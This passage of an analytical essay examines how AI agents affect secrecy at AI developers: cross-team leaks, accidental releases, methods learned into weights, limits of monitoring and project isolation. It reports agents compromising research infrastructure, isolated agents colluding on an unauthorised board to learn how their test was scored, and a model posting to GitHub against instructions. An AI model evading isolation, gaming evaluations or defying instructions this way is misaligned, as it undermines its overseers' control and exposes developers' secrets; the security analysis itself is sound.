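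All of these are the companies' own measurements. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR points out that staff surveys on such questions are hard to calibrate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies and third parties track quantities such as capital's share of research spending, because test scores may not show how much AI does in practice. Anthropic's filing has something close to this. In April, the value of its internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, passed its monthly personnel costs excluding pay in shares. A company selling shares benefits from looking highly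 automated, although it is also liable for false statements in its filing.

### Agents that carry secrets between teams

RAND's Dr. Chen got the whole training recipe because a colleague pasted it into a chat channel. A coding agent could give her another team's secret without anyone pasting anything. Suppose she asks one why her test runs are slow. The agent searches the shared code, finds a fix that the training team has told nobody about, and explains it in its answer. She didn't ask for the secret, and the training team doesn't know she has it.

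An agent running under an engineer's login can usually open any file she can. In a company with loose permissions, the number of files used to provide some protection, because an engineer with access to a million files would never look at most of them. An agent can search them all in minutes. If OpenAI's shared code store was as open as Reuters' sources say, agents made its contents much easier to find even though nobody's permissions changed.

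Agents also replace some conversations between colleagues. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and that one team stopped holding them. Fewer casual conversations should mean fewer accidental leaks of the kind that worried RAND's experts. But a colleague might have noticed when someone asked about something they had no reason to know.

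Internal AI tools can also help a hostile insider find secrets. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns investors that someone could take a job there under a false identity to reach proprietary information. Such a person once had to work out which team held the secret and where it kept its files, but an AI tool can now help with that search. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer they charged in October used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel, which is the same kind of search.

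Agents can also cross boundaries that engineers have set. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. METR's report on the related Hugging Face attack says that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, so this was not a theft of training methods, but it shows that telling agents to work separately is not enough to stop them from sharing information.

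### Two accidental releases

An agent can also send material out of the company without anyone stealing it. In July 2026, OpenAI described a case in which one of its models had posted publicly to GitHub, the code-sharing site, against its instructions. Models learn to program largely from open-source projects, where posting to GitHub is an ordinary last step, so this is an easy mistake for an agent to make. Deleting a post does not make its contents secret again, because other people may already have copied them.

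In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed much more when it shipped a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, that included the program's readable source code, roughly half a million lines. Copies spread online within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data had been exposed. The release did not include Claude's weights, but it showed how the program instructs the model, gives it tools and limits what it can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such "scaffolding and harnesses" as algorithmic insights because they improve what a finished model can do.

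A person caused the Claude Code release, but agents make such mistakes harder to catch. According to Rai, Anthropic engineers each contributed an average of more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September 2026 as in 2024. If engineers spent as long checking code as they did in 2024, each line would get about a forty-fifth of the attention.

### Methods stored in the weights

Developers can make an agent more useful by training it on the company's own work. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. Training on internal code changes a model's weights so that it predicts that code better. If a setting appears in hundreds of files, the model may learn to supply it when an engineer starts a similar file. Training on internal discussions could teach the model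 which ideas a team had abandoned and why.

Reinforcement learning could put research methods into a model's weights without anyone writing them down. If a developer rewards a model for running successful experiments on the company's own systems, the model should come to favour approaches that work there. Its weights would then hold a little of the kind of tacit knowledge that Collins's laser builders could pass on only by working together.

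Someone who stole the weights of a model trained on a developer's internal files could question the model about the developer's methods. The answers would be unreliable, since language models invent plausible details, but a thief with a few chips could test them in small experiments. Stealing the model could therefore give the thief some of the knowledge needed to build one, so protecting the weights also protects some of the developer's methods.

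The size of the file protects those methods only against someone copying it. Anyone who can send the model questions can get short answers from it, and a short answer may be enough to reveal a method. In July 2025, according to AI Frontiers, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. If any of those models had learned xAI's internal code, a stranger could have asked it about the code without copying any weights.

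A model that has learned from a compartment's files therefore belongs in that compartment. If it has learned from ten, only people cleared for all ten should use it, which defeats the purpose of training an assistant for the whole company. The company also has to keep the model's outputs out of the training data for models it sells, since those models might pass some of the methods on to customers. A safer choice is to train the assistant on general code and let it read a project's files only while it works on that project. The secrets then stay in the files and logs, where the company can control who opens them, though the assistant will know less about how the company works.

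### Whether agents make secrets easier to keep

The hopeful argument is that fewer people will need to know each secret. An agent doesn't have dinner with former colleagues or take a job at Meta. Its developer can read everything it writes, cut off its network connection and delete its memory, none of which a company could do to an employee. If each person has a 98 percent chance of keeping a secret, Nevo's illustrative figure, a method that 20 people know has a 33 percent chance of leaking. If three people and a few hundred well-confined agents can do the same work, the chance that one of the people leaks it falls to about 6 percent.

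Staff numbers have not fallen so far. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Rai reports. Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of the company's technical hires, according to Financial Express, but the number of technical hires still grew. More people could therefore leak something now, unless the company has also restricted what each of them can see.

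Logging also has limits, because people can read only a small share of what agents produce. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

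Logs probably help more in tracing a leak than in stopping one. To stop a leak, a monitor would have to detect a secret even when an agent rewords it, so it would need access to the secret. The monitor and its logs would then hold every team's work in one place, which compartments were supposed to prevent. A company can reduce this risk by giving each project its own monitor and log, but it would then be less able to spot agents in different projects working together.

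Agents also help rivals reach the same idea sooner. They can try many more variations than people can, and different companies' agents may suggest similar ones because their models were trained on the same papers. Sometimes two companies' agents run on the same model, rented from a third company. Companies should therefore make the same discoveries independently more often, at least when the ideas take few resources to test. Agents also make stolen code easier to use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

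In the earlier formula for a secret's average life, 1 / (a + b), a is the rate of independent discovery and b is the rate of leaks. Agents might double a, because rivals search faster, and halve b, because fewer people know the secret. An obscure idea with a = 0.25 and b = 0.8 would then last about 13 months instead of 11. An idea that several groups are already pursuing, with a = 3 and the same b, would last a little under two months instead of a little over three. The doubling and halving are invented, but the pattern holds for other figures: agents help a developer keep secrets that it would mostly have lost through its staff, but shorten the life of those that rivals would soon have found.

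Methods may also become obsolete sooner. If everyone's methods improve twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and a method that provides a 2x gain stays ahead for 3.8 months instead of 7.6. Limited compute may prevent such a large speedup, since agents need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Giving an agent access to one project

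Suppose a researcher wants to improve how a mixture-of-experts model spreads tokens among its experts, and she wants an agent to try 40 settings of the balancing correction overnight on a small model. The easy way is to start the agent under her own login. The agent can then read everything she can, including her three projects and the chat archive, and it can reach the internet if she can.

The stricter way is to give the agent its own identity, which works only for this project and expires in the morning. The agent runs in an isolated environment that contains the routing code, the small model and a fixed set of approved software, with no connection to the internet, the chat archive or other projects. When it finishes, it leaves its results in a holding area, where a program checks the files for anything unexpected and the researcher approves what goes into the project's code. The company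 then wipes the environment, stores the log encrypted with the project's own key and keeps the log out of the training data for its general assistant.

Suppose a fault in the test data makes half the runs fail at two in the morning. The data team fixed the same fault last month, and an agent with her login would find the fix and carry on. The isolated agent can only write a question and stop. In the morning the data team's owner replies with a one-line correction, and the company has lost about six hours. If the agent had not known it had a problem, it would not have asked, even if the data team had already solved it, much as Szilard and Fermi did not know that Urey's work bore on theirs.

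People who expect AI companies to become more secretive have suggested, as a partial remedy, giving staff AI assistants that are allowed to read more than the staff are. Such an assistant could read two teams' files and tell them only that they should talk, or give one team a one-line fix from the other's work without revealing the rest. That would fill the gap that Groves's telephone line could not. But the assistant would have access to both teams' secrets, and someone who asked enough careful questions could extract a recipe piece by piece.

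Restrictions on one project also push work to others. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra, its most capable model at the time, to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips it allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips, so OpenAI's total use of chips for this training hardly changed. That total is a poor measure of how much the rules slowed research, since the work on other models may have been less valuable. Strict security rules around one project are likely to move researchers to projects with looser rules, and they may take the same ideas with them.

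### Which to protect first

Aschenbrenner wanted companies to secure their methods first, while Brundage wanted them to start with their weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting insights starts with suitable protection for the weights and then requires further measures. But they allow a company to choose different levels for each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

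Another proposal in the AI safety debate ties the order of protections to how much AI speeds up research. By the time AI makes research ten times faster, a developer's weights should be secure enough that a top-priority Chinese operation would probably fail to steal them within two years. Soon afterwards, algorithmic secrets would need the same protection, as would the company's own chips, to stop intruders from running the model on them for their own research. Weights come first because a thief with enough chips could use a stolen model to develop new methods.

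How soon a developer must secure its methods after securing its weights depends on whether AI agents make progress ten times faster or only do ten times as much work. Suppose a rival's methods improve threefold a year, the developer's improve ten times as fast, and the developer needs three months after securing its weights to secure its methods. In that time its methods improve about 15.6-fold and the rival's 1.3-fold, so a rival that stole everything at the end would gain a factor of about 12, which would be disastrous. If the agents do ten times the work but progress only doubles in speed because chips are the bottleneck, the same theft would gain a factor of about 1.3, which would be tolerable.

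A sceptic with experience in formal security argued that even the first step was impossible, because no company could protect a file in daily use from such an effort for two years, or would accept the isolation needed to try. On that view, developers should plan for what happens after a theft. AI Frontiers also considers the highest of RAND's five security levels for weights too expensive for any single company, and wants the government to share intelligence about attackers and stage practice attacks. In 2025, Google said its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second level. The strictest measures take years to set up, so a developer that waits until its weights are safe before it starts protecting its methods may not be finished when its agents produce its most valuable secrets.
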